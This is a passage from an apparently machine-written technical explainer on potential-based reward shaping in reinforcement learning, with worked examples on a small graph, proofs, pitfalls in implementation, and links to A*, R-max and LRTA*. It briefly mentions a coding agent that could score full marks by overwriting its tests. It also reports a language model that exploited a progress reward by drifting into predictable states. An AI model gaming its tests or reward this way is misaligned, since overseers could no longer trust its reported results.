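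A* returned the worse route with this heuristic because it compares unfinished routes. It stopped before the move from A to B could replace the estimate of 7 with a lower one. The theorem applies to comparisons of finished routes, where the estimates for all intermediate states cancel out.

The shaped costs in the table are also the costs c(s,s′) + h(s′) − h(s) that link A* to Dijkstra's algorithm. With a consistent heuristic, none of these costs is negative. Dijkstra's algorithm needs this because it relies on a path's cost never falling as the path gets longer. Here the move from A to B has a cost of −4, and Dijkstra's algorithm would accept the route through B, at a shaped cost of 2, before expanding A. The lowest-cost route in the graph has not changed, but the algorithm stops before finding it.

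### Counting visits

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives another proof, which uses linear programming (maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints). The planner chooses how often to take each action in each state, instead of choosing a policy directly. Let λ(s,a) be the expected number of times the learner takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The expected return is then the sum of λ(s,a)R(s,a) over all states and actions.

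The planner cannot choose these numbers freely, because the learner has to arrive in a state before it can act there. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, every policy must satisfy

visits to s = μ(s) + γ × (arrivals in s from other moves),

where visits and arrivals are both discounted counts. A move that leaves the learner in s also counts as an arrival.

Now add the shaping reward. Each arrival in s earns γΦ(s), and each action taken from s costs Φ(s). Over the whole run, the potential of s therefore contributes

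Φ(s) × [γ × (arrivals in s) − (visits to s)] = −μ(s)Φ(s).

Summed over all states, the shaping term is −Σ μ(s)Φ(s). It contains no λ, so the planner's choices cannot change it. It raises or lowers the best achievable score without affecting which choice achieves it.

The cancellation depends on F having the same γ as the visit equation. If the trainer used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in a task with γ below 1, some of the λ terms would remain, and the planner could gain by visiting some states more often.

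### When other forms of shaping are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a kind of converse. If F does not have the potential-based form, then there is some environment in which adding it changes the optimal policy. Lu and colleagues give a version of the counterexample with three states. From s₁, the learner can go straight to the final state s₃, or it can go to s₂ first and then to s₃. Suppose F pays nothing after the learner has reached s₃. The detour then earns more shaping than the direct route by

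Δ = F(s₁,s₂) + γF(s₂,s₃) − F(s₁,s₃).

If Δ were zero for every choice of s₁ and s₂, then F would be potential-based, with Φ(s) = −F(s,s₃). So if F is not potential-based, Δ is nonzero for some pair of states. Suppose the direct move has a true reward of Δ/2 and every other move has a true reward of zero. If Δ is positive, the direct route is truly better by Δ/2, but with shaping the detour is better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the detour is truly better by |Δ|/2, but with shaping the direct route is better by |Δ|/2.

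For example, suppose γ = 1 and entering s₂ earns a bonus of 3. Then Δ = 3, and the direct move gets a true reward of 1.5. The detour earns nothing in the true task, but it earns 3 in the shaped task and beats the direct route there.

This environment is built to break one particular F, so the result does not show that every other form of shaping does harm in every task. On the example graph with γ = 1, a bonus of 1 for entering A is not potential-based, since each lap collects it again. But each lap still lowers the return by 2 − 1 = 1, so S-A-B-G is still the best route. The optimum changes only when the bonus reaches 2 and laps no longer lower the return. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler case. If F is a copy of the true reward, adding it doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged, yet F is not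 potential-based in any task where the learner's actions affect its return.

The trainer's freedom depends on what is known about the task. The original converse assumes that nothing is known about the transitions, so any state might lead to any other. Jenner and colleagues show that ruling out some transitions often doesn't give the trainer more freedom. For example, a trainer might know that a robot moves one square at a time on a grid, but not where the walls are. If the robot can control which neighbouring square it enters in at least one of the environments that remain possible, potential-based shaping is still the only additive form that is safe for all of those environments and every true reward.

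They also prove an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. Shaping is safe for every true reward only if all policies earn the same expected return when the true reward is zero and the learner receives only F. If one policy earns more than another from F alone, some true reward will be too weak to outweigh that difference.

A trainer who knows the exact transition probabilities has more options. Suppose an action leads to each of two states with probability one half, and F pays 1 for landing in one and −1 for landing in the other. The average bonus is zero, so it has no effect on the optimum, whatever the true reward. If the probabilities were actually 0.6 and 0.4, the action would gain 0.2 on average, which could change the best policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the full set of safe changes when the transitions, the discount and the true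 reward are all fixed. The trainer can choose any new value for each state and adjust the rewards in any way that gives those values and keeps the same actions best. But checking this condition requires knowing which actions are best, and a trainer who knew that would have little need for a progress signal.

Checking that the learner can't collect a bonus repeatedly is also not enough. On the example graph, a bonus of 2 for moving from S to B is available only once per episode, because B leads only to G. It still lowers the cost of S-B-G from 6 to 4, making that the best route. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, makes the same point about one-time bonuses for reaching milestones. The paper claims no guarantee for its generated rewards, which could also include penalties for making no progress, because they did not follow the potential-based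 form.

### What the theorem does not cover

By the theorem, adding a potential-based reward preserves the optimum of the true reward even when the trainer chose that true reward badly. On the example graph with γ = 0.5, shuttling between S and A forever has a return of −2, and the best route to the goal has a return of −2.25. Adding a reward based on potentials of −5, −4, −3 and 0, which are an accurate guide to the undiscounted distance to G, raises both returns by 5, to 3 and 2.75, so shuttling is still optimal. Similarly, if a coding agent can get full marks by overwriting its tests, a potential-based reward for writing good code will not make overwriting them any less optimal.

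The theorem also does not show that shaping helps. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning speed depends on the choice of potential, even though the optimum does not. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) warns that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but describes the damage as limited because the optimal policy stays the same.

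That limit is only reassuring if training gets close to the optimum. Suppose a Q-learner runs on the example graph with the overestimating heuristic as its potential. All its table entries start at zero, γ and η are both 1, and it always takes the action with the highest entry. If its first trip is S-A-B-G, the shaped rewards set the entry for S→A to −4, for A→B to 4, and for B→G to −1. On the second trip, the entry for S→B is still zero, so the learner takes that action, and the entry becomes −1 − 1 = −2. Since −2 is higher than −4, the learner takes this worse route on every later trip.

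One random move from S to A would fix this. The entry for S→A would rise to −4 + 4 = 0, and the learner would switch to the better route and stay there as the entries settled at −1 for S→A and −2 for S→B. Without shaping, the same learner doesn't need the random move. After an identical first trip, it tries S→B once, finds that it costs 6, and settles on S-A-B-G after a few more trips.

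## Conditions that break the guarantee

A potential can be badly wrong without changing the optimal policy because the potentials of intermediate states cancel, but this cancellation is easy to break in code. It depends on the potential at the end of an episode, on the discount factor, and on the learner receiving the shaping rewards unaltered. A mistake in any of these can make a worse policy optimal under the shaped reward, even if the potential is good.

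### A potential left over at the end

Consider an episode that stops in state s_N after N steps, and let U be its discounted true reward. The potentials of the states in between cancel, so the shaped return is

U_Φ = U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The learner cannot affect Φ(s₀), but its actions help determine where and when the episode stops. Unless Φ(s_N) is zero, the shaping therefore rewards stopping in some states more than others.

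Grześ gives an example with two goals. From a state with a potential of 0, the learner can enter goal g₁, which has a reward of 0, or goal g₂, which has a reward of 100. The potential is 1,000 at g₁ and 10 at g₂. With shaping, the reward becomes 1,000γ for entering g₁ and 100 + 10γ for entering g₂. The shaped reward therefore favors g₁ when 990γ is greater than 100, or γ is above 10/99 (about 0.101). At γ = 0.99, the shaped reward is 990 for g₁ and 109.9 for g₂.

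In a doctoral thesis, Grześ first proposed giving no shaping reward on the step into a goal. This fixes the example but not the general problem. Suppose the learner has to pass through an anteroom before each goal, and the anterooms to g₁ and g₂ have potentials of 1,000 and 10. The learner gains 1,000γ on entering the first anteroom and never loses it. Setting the goal's potential to zero and still giving the shaping reward solves the problem. The step from the anteroom into g₁ then gives γ × 0 − 1,000, which cancels the earlier gain.

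The potential has to be zero wherever an episode stops, including at failures. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that this in effect makes the potential depend on time. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) states the theorem in that form, with a separate potential for each time step and zero at the last one.

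Setting the potential to zero at terminal states has side effects during training. If potentials are negative elsewhere, as they are when Φ = −h, a step into any terminal state receives a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is positive even when that state is a failure. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured this in a small grid world where the agent has to find a gap in a line of lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance, a step into the lava halfway to the goal gives a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Entering the lava is still never optimal, because an episode that ends there has the same shaping total as one that reaches the goal, and only the goal gives a true reward. But an untrained agent has not yet learned this. During the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes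 ended in the lava with this potential, compared with 23% without shaping.

Zero terminal potentials also remove any credit for getting close to the goal. If the only true reward is for reaching it, every episode that ends before reaching the goal has the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀). For this reason, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero terminal potentials and gives up the guarantee for faster learning.

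### Time limits

A time limit can also break the guarantee by ending an episode in a state with nonzero potential. Suppose that entering G on the example graph gives a reward of 10, that γ = 1, and that episodes stop after three moves. The trainer sets Φ(A) = 10 and all other potentials to zero. The route S-A-B-G returns 10 − 5 = 5. A learner that moves S-A-S-A instead loses 3 on its moves and ends at A. It enters A twice and leaves once, so it keeps 10 in shaping reward and returns 7. If the trainer counts the potential of the last state as zero, S-A-S-A returns −3 and reaching the goal is better again.

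*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains the rule by noting that shaping normally takes back a state's potential on the next step, which can't happen after the last step.

The rule assumes that the learning algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending, and many algorithms do not. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), a paper on a software library for training environments, distinguishes termination, where the task is over, from truncation, where the trainer stops the run before the task is over. After a termination no more reward can follow, so the algorithm uses a value of zero for the last state. After a truncation the learner could have gone on, so the algorithm adds its own estimate of the last state's value, which is known as bootstrapping. For example, if a car race ends after the last lap, it doesn't matter whether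 the car would crash just past the finish line. If only the recording ends there, the car should drive as though the race continued.

Treating time limits as real endings can change what an agent learns even without reward shaping. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a Q-learner trained this way on a small grid with two goals failed to learn the policy that is best without a limit.

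With shaping, the value that the algorithm estimates is V(s_N) − Φ(s_N), where V is the value in the true task. If the estimate is accurate, the return with bootstrapping is

U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) + γᴺ[V(s_N) − Φ(s_N)] = U + γᴺV(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

When a trainer bootstraps at time limits, the leftover potential cancels without any special rule. The trainer should therefore keep the ordinary potential there, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar do, and set it to zero only at real endings. Bootstrapping at a time limit while also setting the potential to zero would leave −γᴺΦ(s_N) in the return and penalise the learner for being in a promising state when time runs out.

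### The same potential at every goal

Many natural estimates, such as a progress score that might end at 100%, are not zero at the goal. Grześ shows that giving every goal the same potential C is safe if γ = 1 and every episode ends at a goal, because the shaping rewards then sum to C − Φ(s₀) for all policies.

Both conditions are necessary. With γ = 0.9 and C = −100, the leftover term is −81 for an episode of two moves and −72.9 for an episode of three, so the learner gains 8.1 by taking an extra move. Even with γ = 1, if a failure state has a potential of zero, the learner can avoid the −100 by ending the episode there.

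A trainer can, however, add a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state and leave the terminal states at zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that each ordinary step then earns c(1 − γ) less and the last step c less, so the discounted total of every completed episode falls by exactly c. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that such a shift alters the incentive to end an episode. The shift does change the reward on each step, which can affect training, but it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

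### A mismatched discount factor

Suppose the learner discounts its return by γ, but the shaping reward uses another factor, β, so that F = βΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The potential of an intermediate state s_t now enters the return with weight βγᵗ⁻¹ and leaves it with weight γᵗ. With a terminal potential of zero, the shaping total is

−Φ(s₀) + (β − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᴺ⁻²Φ(s_{N−1})].

The terms in the brackets depend on which states the learner visits and for how long. If β is larger than γ, the learner receives a small reward for every step it spends in a state with a positive potential and a small penalty for every step in a state with a negative one. If β is smaller than γ, the reward and the penalty are swapped.

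The most common version of this mistake is probably F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which looks like a plain measure of progress but sets β = 1. Suppose a learner with γ = 0.9 is in a state with a potential of 2, where it can either wait or move to a goal with a reward of 1. Under the plain difference, entering the goal gives 1 − 2 = −1 and waiting gives 0, so it is best to wait forever. Under the correct formula, each wait gives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, and waiting forever adds up to −2. Entering the goal still gives −1, so it is better by 1, as in the true task.

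The correct formula can look odd in training logs. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split it into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

If potentials are negative, the second part gives the agent a small reward on every step, even when it bumps into a wall. This does not change the optimum as long as the return uses the same γ, but logs often contain undiscounted totals. In three of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's runs that never learned, episodes that ran out of time had undiscounted totals of 2.51 to 2.77, while successful ones had 2.11 to 2.14. To test whether these per-step rewards had caused the agent to loop, they added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turned the rewards into penalties. Two of ten new runs still never learned, so the per-step rewards alone do not explain the failure.

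*Event2Reward* (2026), which trains robots with a model's predictions of their progress, follows both rules. It uses the learner's own discount factor in the potential difference and assigns zero potential to terminal states.

### Clipping and keeping only the gains

Trainers often process rewards before the learner receives them, for example by clipping them to a fixed range so that a single large reward doesn't destabilise training. But shaping rewards cancel only if the learner receives them in full, so clipping can break the guarantee.

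Clipping shaping rewards can change which route is optimal. In the example graph, the overestimating heuristic with γ = 1 gives shaping rewards of −3, 5 and 2 on the route S-A-B-G, and of 2 and 2 on S-B-G, so both routes total 4. If the trainer clips each shaping reward to the range from −2 to 2, S-A-B-G gets −2 + 2 + 2 = 2, while S-B-G still gets 4. Their returns are then −5 + 2 = −3 and −6 + 4 = −2, so the worse route becomes optimal. Clipping the potential before taking differences avoids the problem, because the clipped potential is still a potential.

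Some trainers reward progress but do not penalize setbacks, using F = max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)). On any loop where the potential changes, its rises equal its falls, so the learner gains reward on every lap. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this reward in two grid worlds, with straight-line distance as the potential. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and can earn a discounted total of about 2, while reaching the goal earns at most 1 in true reward. None of the 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. When the reward used the full difference in the same potential, all ten runs learned the task in the world without lava, and seven of ten did in the world with lava.

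### Rescaling

Multiplying all shaping rewards by one constant is safe, since it only multiplies the potential. A factor that changes during an episode is not. If the factor is k_t on the step that leaves s_t, the potential of s_t enters with factor k_{t−1} and leaves with k_t, so the amount

γᵗ(k_{t−1} − k_t)Φ(s_t)

remains in the return. This happens when software divides each reward by a running estimate of how much returns vary. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used such a tool and note that it makes the cancellation only approximate. The leftover should be small once the running estimate settles down.

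Group-relative training rescales rewards more drastically, because many versions subtract the group's average reward and then divide by the standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that dividing changes the objective even without shaping, because the weight of each task's update then depends on the sampled answers and the current policy.

The division can also make a tiny progress reward dominate. Suppose two attempts at a task both fail, and a progress term gives them 0.01 and 0.03. After subtraction and division, their scores are −1 and 1, the same as for a failure worth 0 and a success worth 10. Making the progress term ten times smaller changes nothing. (If the algorithm scores whole attempts, correct shaping with γ = 1 cannot cause this. Attempts at the same task share a starting state, so they all get the same shaping total, and subtracting the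 average removes it.)

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a progress term under this kind of training with a language model that performs household tasks in a text-based simulation. The model predicted its next observation and received a reward of 0.1 times the change in its accuracy between steps. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per episode, while the reward for success was 10. But the algorithm scored steps individually, and when every attempt in a group failed, the division magnified small differences in the progress reward. The model drifted into situations it could predict perfectly, and its success rate fell to about 1%, compared with 49.5% for training without the signal. Reducing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help. Removing only the division raised success to 51.6%, but a run with neither the division nor the signal reached 52.6%, so the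 signal itself provided no benefit.

Wang notes that the theorem does not formally cover this reward, because the potential depends on the model's own predictions and so changes with the policy. The experiment still shows that the collapse would not have happened without the division. *TACO* (2026), which adds a difference of potentials under similar normalisation, describes the theorem as support for its design, not as a guarantee for the whole system.

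### Several learners

A leftover potential can also create a new equilibrium in a game. Grześ uses a two-round game in which two agents share every reward. In the first round, agent 1 alone chooses between a safe branch and a risky one. The safe branch gives a reward of 9 whatever happens next. On the risky branch, each agent picks a or b, and they get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they differ. The agents can settle on matching, or on the safe branch if agent 1 cannot predict agent 2. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because either agent would gain by changing its choice.

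Suppose the state after a mismatch has potential M, every other state has potential zero, and γ = 1. A mismatch then returns M − 10. If M is above 20, this is more than the 10 for matching, so neither agent wants to change its choice and the mismatch becomes an equilibrium. With M = 30, a mismatch returns 20, and both original equilibria disappear because agent 1 gains by switching from either one to a mismatch. Setting the potential to zero in the final states restores the original game. If each agent has its own potential, each potential must be zero in those states.

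### A checklist for code

1. List every way an episode can stop: success, failure, time limit, crash. Where the algorithm treats the stop as final, use −Φ(s) as the last shaping reward. If a model supplies the potential, overwrite its output with zero there, because training will not make it zero.
2. Where the algorithm bootstraps at a time limit, keep the ordinary potential. Compute it from the last state of the old episode, not from the first state of the next one.
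3. Take the discount factor in the shaping reward from the same variable that the learner uses.
4. Apply any clipping to the potential, never to the differences, and keep the negative differences. Use one fixed scale factor for the whole run.
5. Look for code that divides rewards by the spread of a batch or group. Log the true reward and the shaping reward separately, and compare a run without the division.
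6. Record some episodes from the same start, including loops, failures and timeouts. Add up the discounted shaping rewards exactly as the learner receives them. Each total should equal −Φ(s₀) times the scale factor. For an episode that stops at a bootstrapped time limit, first subtract γᴺΦ(s_N), times the same factor.
7. With several learners, repeat the test for each one, using its own potential.

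## What admissibility and consistency mean for a learner

Search needs an admissible heuristic to guarantee an optimal path, while the shaping theorem holds for any potential. Admissibility and consistency still matter for learning because they affect which actions the learner tries. Shaping does not change which route is best, but a learner that stops trying that route too early will not find it.

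### Consistency and shaped costs

With Φ = −h and γ = 1, a move from s to s′ at cost c has the shaped cost

c + h(s′) − h(s).

A move's shaped cost is nonnegative exactly when h(s) ≤ c + h(s′), which is the consistency condition for that move. A heuristic is therefore consistent if and only if it is zero at every goal and makes no shaped cost negative. The table applies this test to two admissible heuristics from the earlier A* traces.

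| Move or route | True cost | Shaped, h = 4, 3, 2, 0 | Shaped, h = 4, 4, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A→S | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| S→B | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| A→B | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| B→G | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| S-A-B-G | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| S-B-G | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The first heuristic is consistent, and the second is not. Both leave S-A-B-G better by 1, as the shaping theorem guarantees.

The shaped costs also explain why A* with a consistent heuristic is the same as Dijkstra's algorithm. Along a path from the start s₀ to a state s, they add up to

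g(s) + h(s) − h(s₀) = f(s) − h(s₀).

Dijkstra's algorithm expands the state with the lowest path cost so far. With shaped costs, each state's path cost is f minus h(s₀), which is the same for every state, so the algorithm expands states in order of f, as A* does. With the consistent heuristic, A* expanded S, A, B and G at f = 4, 4, 4 and 5, and Dijkstra's algorithm expands them at shaped path costs of 0, 0, 0 and 1.

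With the inconsistent heuristic, some shaped costs are negative, so Dijkstra's algorithm expands B at −1 and then finds a path through A that reaches B at 1 − 3 = −2. This is why A* had to reopen B.

### Discounting and random outcomes

With rewards, a discount and random outcomes, consistency means that Φ is zero at terminal states and that, in every state and for every action,

Φ(s) ≥ r + γE[Φ(s′)].

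Here r is the expected reward and E is the average over possible next states. Moving Φ(s) to the other side shows that no action has a positive expected shaped reward. No policy can then earn more than zero in the shaped task. The optimal value there is V*(s) − Φ(s), so Φ(s) ≥ V*(s), which means that Φ is admissible. Admissibility alone is weaker, because it lets some moves have a positive shaped reward as long as the expected total from every state is at most zero. (An improvable estimate, which matters for learning speed, satisfies the reverse inequality for at least one action in each state.)

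A heuristic that is consistent for search may not be consistent for a learner that discounts. At γ = 0.9, the optimal discounted costs from S, A and B are 4.33, 3.7 and 3. The estimates 4, 3 and 2 are still admissible, but the move from S to A breaks consistency, because 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 is less than 4. The perfect undiscounted heuristic is inadmissible, because its value of 5 at S exceeds 4.33. If every move costs 1, discounting the heuristic as Gehring and colleagues do fixes this, and a consistent h stays consistent.

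Random outcomes also cause a problem for Dijkstra's algorithm, which assumes that each move leads to one known state. The usual condition for applying it to a random task is that, under the optimal policy, every outcome of a move brings the robot closer to the goal. Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026), in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, prove that a weaker condition is enough. For each action, they take the expected cost of that action followed by optimal behaviour, then subtract the optimal expected cost of reaching the goal when starting in the cell the robot meant to enter. If none of these differences is negative, running Dijkstra's algorithm with them as move costs gives the optimal policy.

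Suppose a robot makes a move of cost 1 towards a cell with a remaining cost of 4, but one time in ten it slips into a cell with a remaining cost of 14. The action's expected cost is 1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 6. The slip raises the remaining cost, which violates the usual condition, but the action's expected cost exceeds the intended cell's remaining cost by 6 − 4 = 2, so the weaker condition holds. In a simulated warehouse with slips, Arief and colleagues found that the usual condition held in only about half of the states, while these differences stayed non-negative up to a slip probability of 0.30. The differences depend on the optimal costs, which are unknown at first, so their program estimates them by running Dijkstra's algorithm several times per episode. It matched a standard planner that had the true probabilities, with 4.5 to 19.3 times less planning work.

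### Shaping as a set of starting values

For a tabular Q-learner, shaping has the same effect as changing the starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this by comparing two learners that have the same experiences and learning rate. The first starts with Q₀(s,a) and receives shaping rewards defined by a potential function Φ. The second starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives only the true rewards.

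Suppose that, at some point in training, each of the second learner's entries is still higher than the first learner's by Φ(s). Both then see a move from s to s′ with reward r. The first learner changes its entry in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a).

The second learner's error is

r + γ max [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)].

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both entries change by the same amount, so the gap is still Φ(s) after the update and, by induction, throughout the run.

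The learners also behave alike, because within a state the second learner's entries are all higher by the same amount, and most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between entries. These rules include always taking the action with the highest entry, and doing so with occasional random moves. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to related methods, including those that carry a reward back over several steps.

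Wiewiora therefore recommends that trainers who store values in a table initialize them to the potential Φ and leave the rewards unchanged. This avoids the errors that come from clipping shaping rewards or using the wrong discount factor. Initialization is still equivalent to shaping only if Φ is zero at terminal states, because a Q-learner treats the value of a terminal state as zero.

Murphy restates the equivalence only for tables. A neural network is hard to initialize to chosen values because its parameters affect many states. Grzes and Kudenko (2009) write in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that shaping also helps some networks because it supplies the estimate throughout training, while the network's initial values would change rapidly.

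### Why optimistic starting values help

The equivalence explains why the Q-learner with the overestimating heuristic got stuck on S-B-G. It behaves like an unshaped learner that starts with −7 for both moves from A, although the better one is worth −4. After the first trip along S-A-B-G, its entry for S→A is −1 − 7 = −8. It then tries S→B, whose entry settles at −6. Since −6 is higher than −8, it never goes back to A to correct the −7.

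An admissible potential prevents this in tasks without randomness. Every entry starts at or above its true value, since Φ(s) ≥ V*(s) ≥ Q*(s,a). Updates keep it there, because a target that uses entries at or above their true values is itself at least

r + γV*(s′) = Q*(s,a).

If a learner that always takes the highest entry reaches a point where repeating its route changes nothing, the highest entry at the start equals the return of that route. That entry is also at least V*(s₀), so the route is optimal. The learner does not need random moves to find it.

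Suppose the potential comes from the consistent heuristic, η = 1, and the first trip is S-A-B-G. Both entries at S are then −4, so the learner may try S→B next. If it does, the entry for S→B falls to −3 − 3 = −6, and the learner never chooses it again, because the entry for S→A cannot fall below its true value of −5.

With a consistent potential, entries also never rise. The condition Φ(s) ≥ r + γΦ(s′) means that the first update of an entry cannot raise it, and as entries fall, later targets can only fall too. With the inconsistent heuristic, a learner that takes the worse route, from S to B, first raises the entry for S→B from −4 to −3 and later lowers it to −6. The final policy is still optimal despite this temporary rise.

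The starting values also affect how long the learner takes to reach the goal for the first time. Wiewiora notes that this can take time exponential in the number of states and actions if the values start too low, but only polynomial time if they start high enough and moves are not random. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, showed that a trainer can make learning tractable by changing the starting values or by penalising every action. Starting values of zero are optimistic if every action is penalised, but too low if the only reward is 1 at the goal.

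Random outcomes weaken the guarantee. A few unlucky results can push the entry for the best action below its true value, and a learner that always takes the highest entry may then abandon that action.

### R-max and the value of an unknown state

R-max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2002, avoids this problem by treating a state-action pair as unknown until it has tried that pair m times. It learns a model of the task, and when it plans, it assumes that any unknown pair leads to an imaginary state worth V_max, the highest return possible in the task. Its plans therefore lead it towards unknown pairs that might be worth trying. With high probability, R-max acts near-optimally on all but a limited number of steps, and that number grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

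*Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) adapted shaping to learners of this kind. According to Grześ and Kudenko, the paper proved that R-max keeps its guarantee if the potential is admissible. Grześ later argued that the admissibility requirement came from a mistake.

The argument uses the leftover potential from the previous section. R-max plans only as far as the first unknown state, s_N, so that state acts as a terminal state in the plan. Adding the shaping rewards along a path to it, Grześ gets

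(true rewards on the way) + γᴺ[V_max + Φ(s_N)] − Φ(s₀).

In this formula, an unknown state is worth V_max + Φ(s_N). This is at least V_max whenever Φ(s_N) is zero or more, so the learner stays optimistic even if Φ is not admissible. Grześ found that Asmuth and colleagues had mistakenly added a V_max term to their version of the formula, and concluded that this error was why they needed admissibility. Under the corrected condition, Φ must be non-negative at unknown states and zero at known terminal states, and it can take any value elsewhere.

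Admissibility is still necessary if the estimate replaces V_max instead of being added to it. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) use R-max this way in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* and credit the method to Asmuth and colleagues. They give each unknown state-action pair the value U(s,a), an estimate that must be at least Q*(s,a). If the trainer uses Φ(s) for U(s,a), the value of an unknown state is optimistic only if Φ is admissible.

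The choice affects how much the learner explores. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the largest reward is 1, so V_max = 10. The learner already knows a policy worth 6, and an unknown state lies three steps away with no rewards in between. Going there is therefore worth 0.729 times the state's value. Plain R-max assumes that value is V_max, which makes the trip worth 7.29. This is more than 6, so the learner explores the state.

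| Estimate and true value | Actual value now | With Φ alone | With V_max + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ = 5, V* = 4 (admissible) | 2.9 | 3.6: skips it, correctly | 10.9: visits it |
| Φ = 2, V* = 9 (too low) | 6.6 | 1.5: skips it, wrongly | 8.7: visits it |

With Φ alone, a good estimate can let the learner skip whole regions, much as A* ignores states whose f is above the optimal cost. But if the estimate is too low, the learner may never find the best policy. With V_max + Φ, the learner still considers every unknown state that plain R-max would, though the potential can lead it to visit promising ones first. This is safer when the quality of the estimate is unknown, and Grześ notes that the potential only needs to rank the unknown states. If Φ is zero at all unknown states, shaping has no effect on exploration, however accurate the potential is elsewhere.

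Strehl and colleagues also derived limits on how many steps a learner with an admissible estimate can act badly. For R-max, the limit grows with the number of state-action pairs for which U(s,a) is at least V*(s) − ε, where ε is the tolerated loss. A potential gives every action in a state the same value, and an admissible potential is never below V*(s), so every pair counts. A better potential can therefore lower this limit only by lowering V_max, although it may still reduce exploration in practice.

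The limit for Delayed Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that averages several experiences before each update, depends more directly on accuracy because it grows with the sum of U(s,a) − V*(s) over all state-action pairs. The analysis assumes discounting and rewards between 0 and 1, but the example graph can still illustrate the sum. A potential of zero everywhere gives 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21, and the consistent heuristic gives 5, since it is too optimistic by 1 for each of the five moves.

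An admissible potential may be hard to write by hand. Grzes and Kudenko derive one from an optimistic model in which every move is possible and always works as intended. For a robot, the model ignores walls and slippery floors, much as a relaxed problem does in search. The program solves this model, uses the result as the potential, and updates the model as it gains experience. They note a small risk that these updates will make the potential inadmissible.

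### Real-time search

Some search programs have to move before they have planned a whole route, and they improve their heuristic as they go. The standard example is Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), which Korf introduced in 1990. In each state s, it works as follows.

1. For each neighbour s′, compute c(s,s′) + h(s′).
2. Replace h(s) with the lowest of these sums.
3. Move to the neighbour that gave the lowest sum.

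When the program reaches the goal, it starts again and keeps the updated estimates. Suppose it begins on the example graph with a consistent heuristic that assigns 4, 3, 2 and 0 to S, A, B and G. The first trip follows S-A-B-G and raises h(B) to 3. The second raises h(A) to 4, and the third raises h(S) to 5, which makes all the estimates exact.

With the overestimating heuristic, 4, 7, 2, 0, the program compares 1 + 7 = 8 through A with 3 + 2 = 5 through B, and goes to B. After it learns that h(B) should be 3, it compares 8 with 6 and still goes to B. It never visits A, so it never corrects h(A) = 7. Starting with an admissible heuristic prevents this for the same reason as in Q-learning: the program could settle on a worse route only if it overestimated the better one.

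Real-time dynamic programming, or RTDP, extends LRTA* to moves with random outcomes by using the expected cost over all possible next states. This requires knowing the probability of each outcome, but it keeps a single unlucky outcome from distorting the values. If the starting values are admissible and the goal is always reachable, repeated trials lead to an optimal policy from the start state. RTDP concentrates on states its current policy visits and can leave many others unexplored. It does not show when its values are accurate enough to stop. Labelled RTDP marks states whose values have settled and, as Arief and colleagues note, has a convergence bound that the plain version lacks.

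RTDP can also reduce the computation R-max needs, since R-max otherwise has to solve its whole model again whenever a state-action pair becomes known. Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) used RTDP to speed up R-max and a related algorithm, with little loss in the algorithms' guarantees.

Optimism does not always lead to the fastest exploration. In *Exploring Unknown Environments with Real-Time Search or Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig (1998) studied LRTA* in an unknown environment with a given goal location. With no heuristic knowledge and as much lookahead as possible, LRTA* always goes to the nearest unvisited state. Koenig showed that other methods with no heuristic knowledge have a better worst case, although researchers had believed that LRTA*'s approach was a good way to explore.

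### Shaping in a policy gradient

Admissibility has no such role in a basic policy gradient, which uses complete returns and has no table of values to start high. If G_t is the discounted true return from step t onwards, correct shaping changes it to

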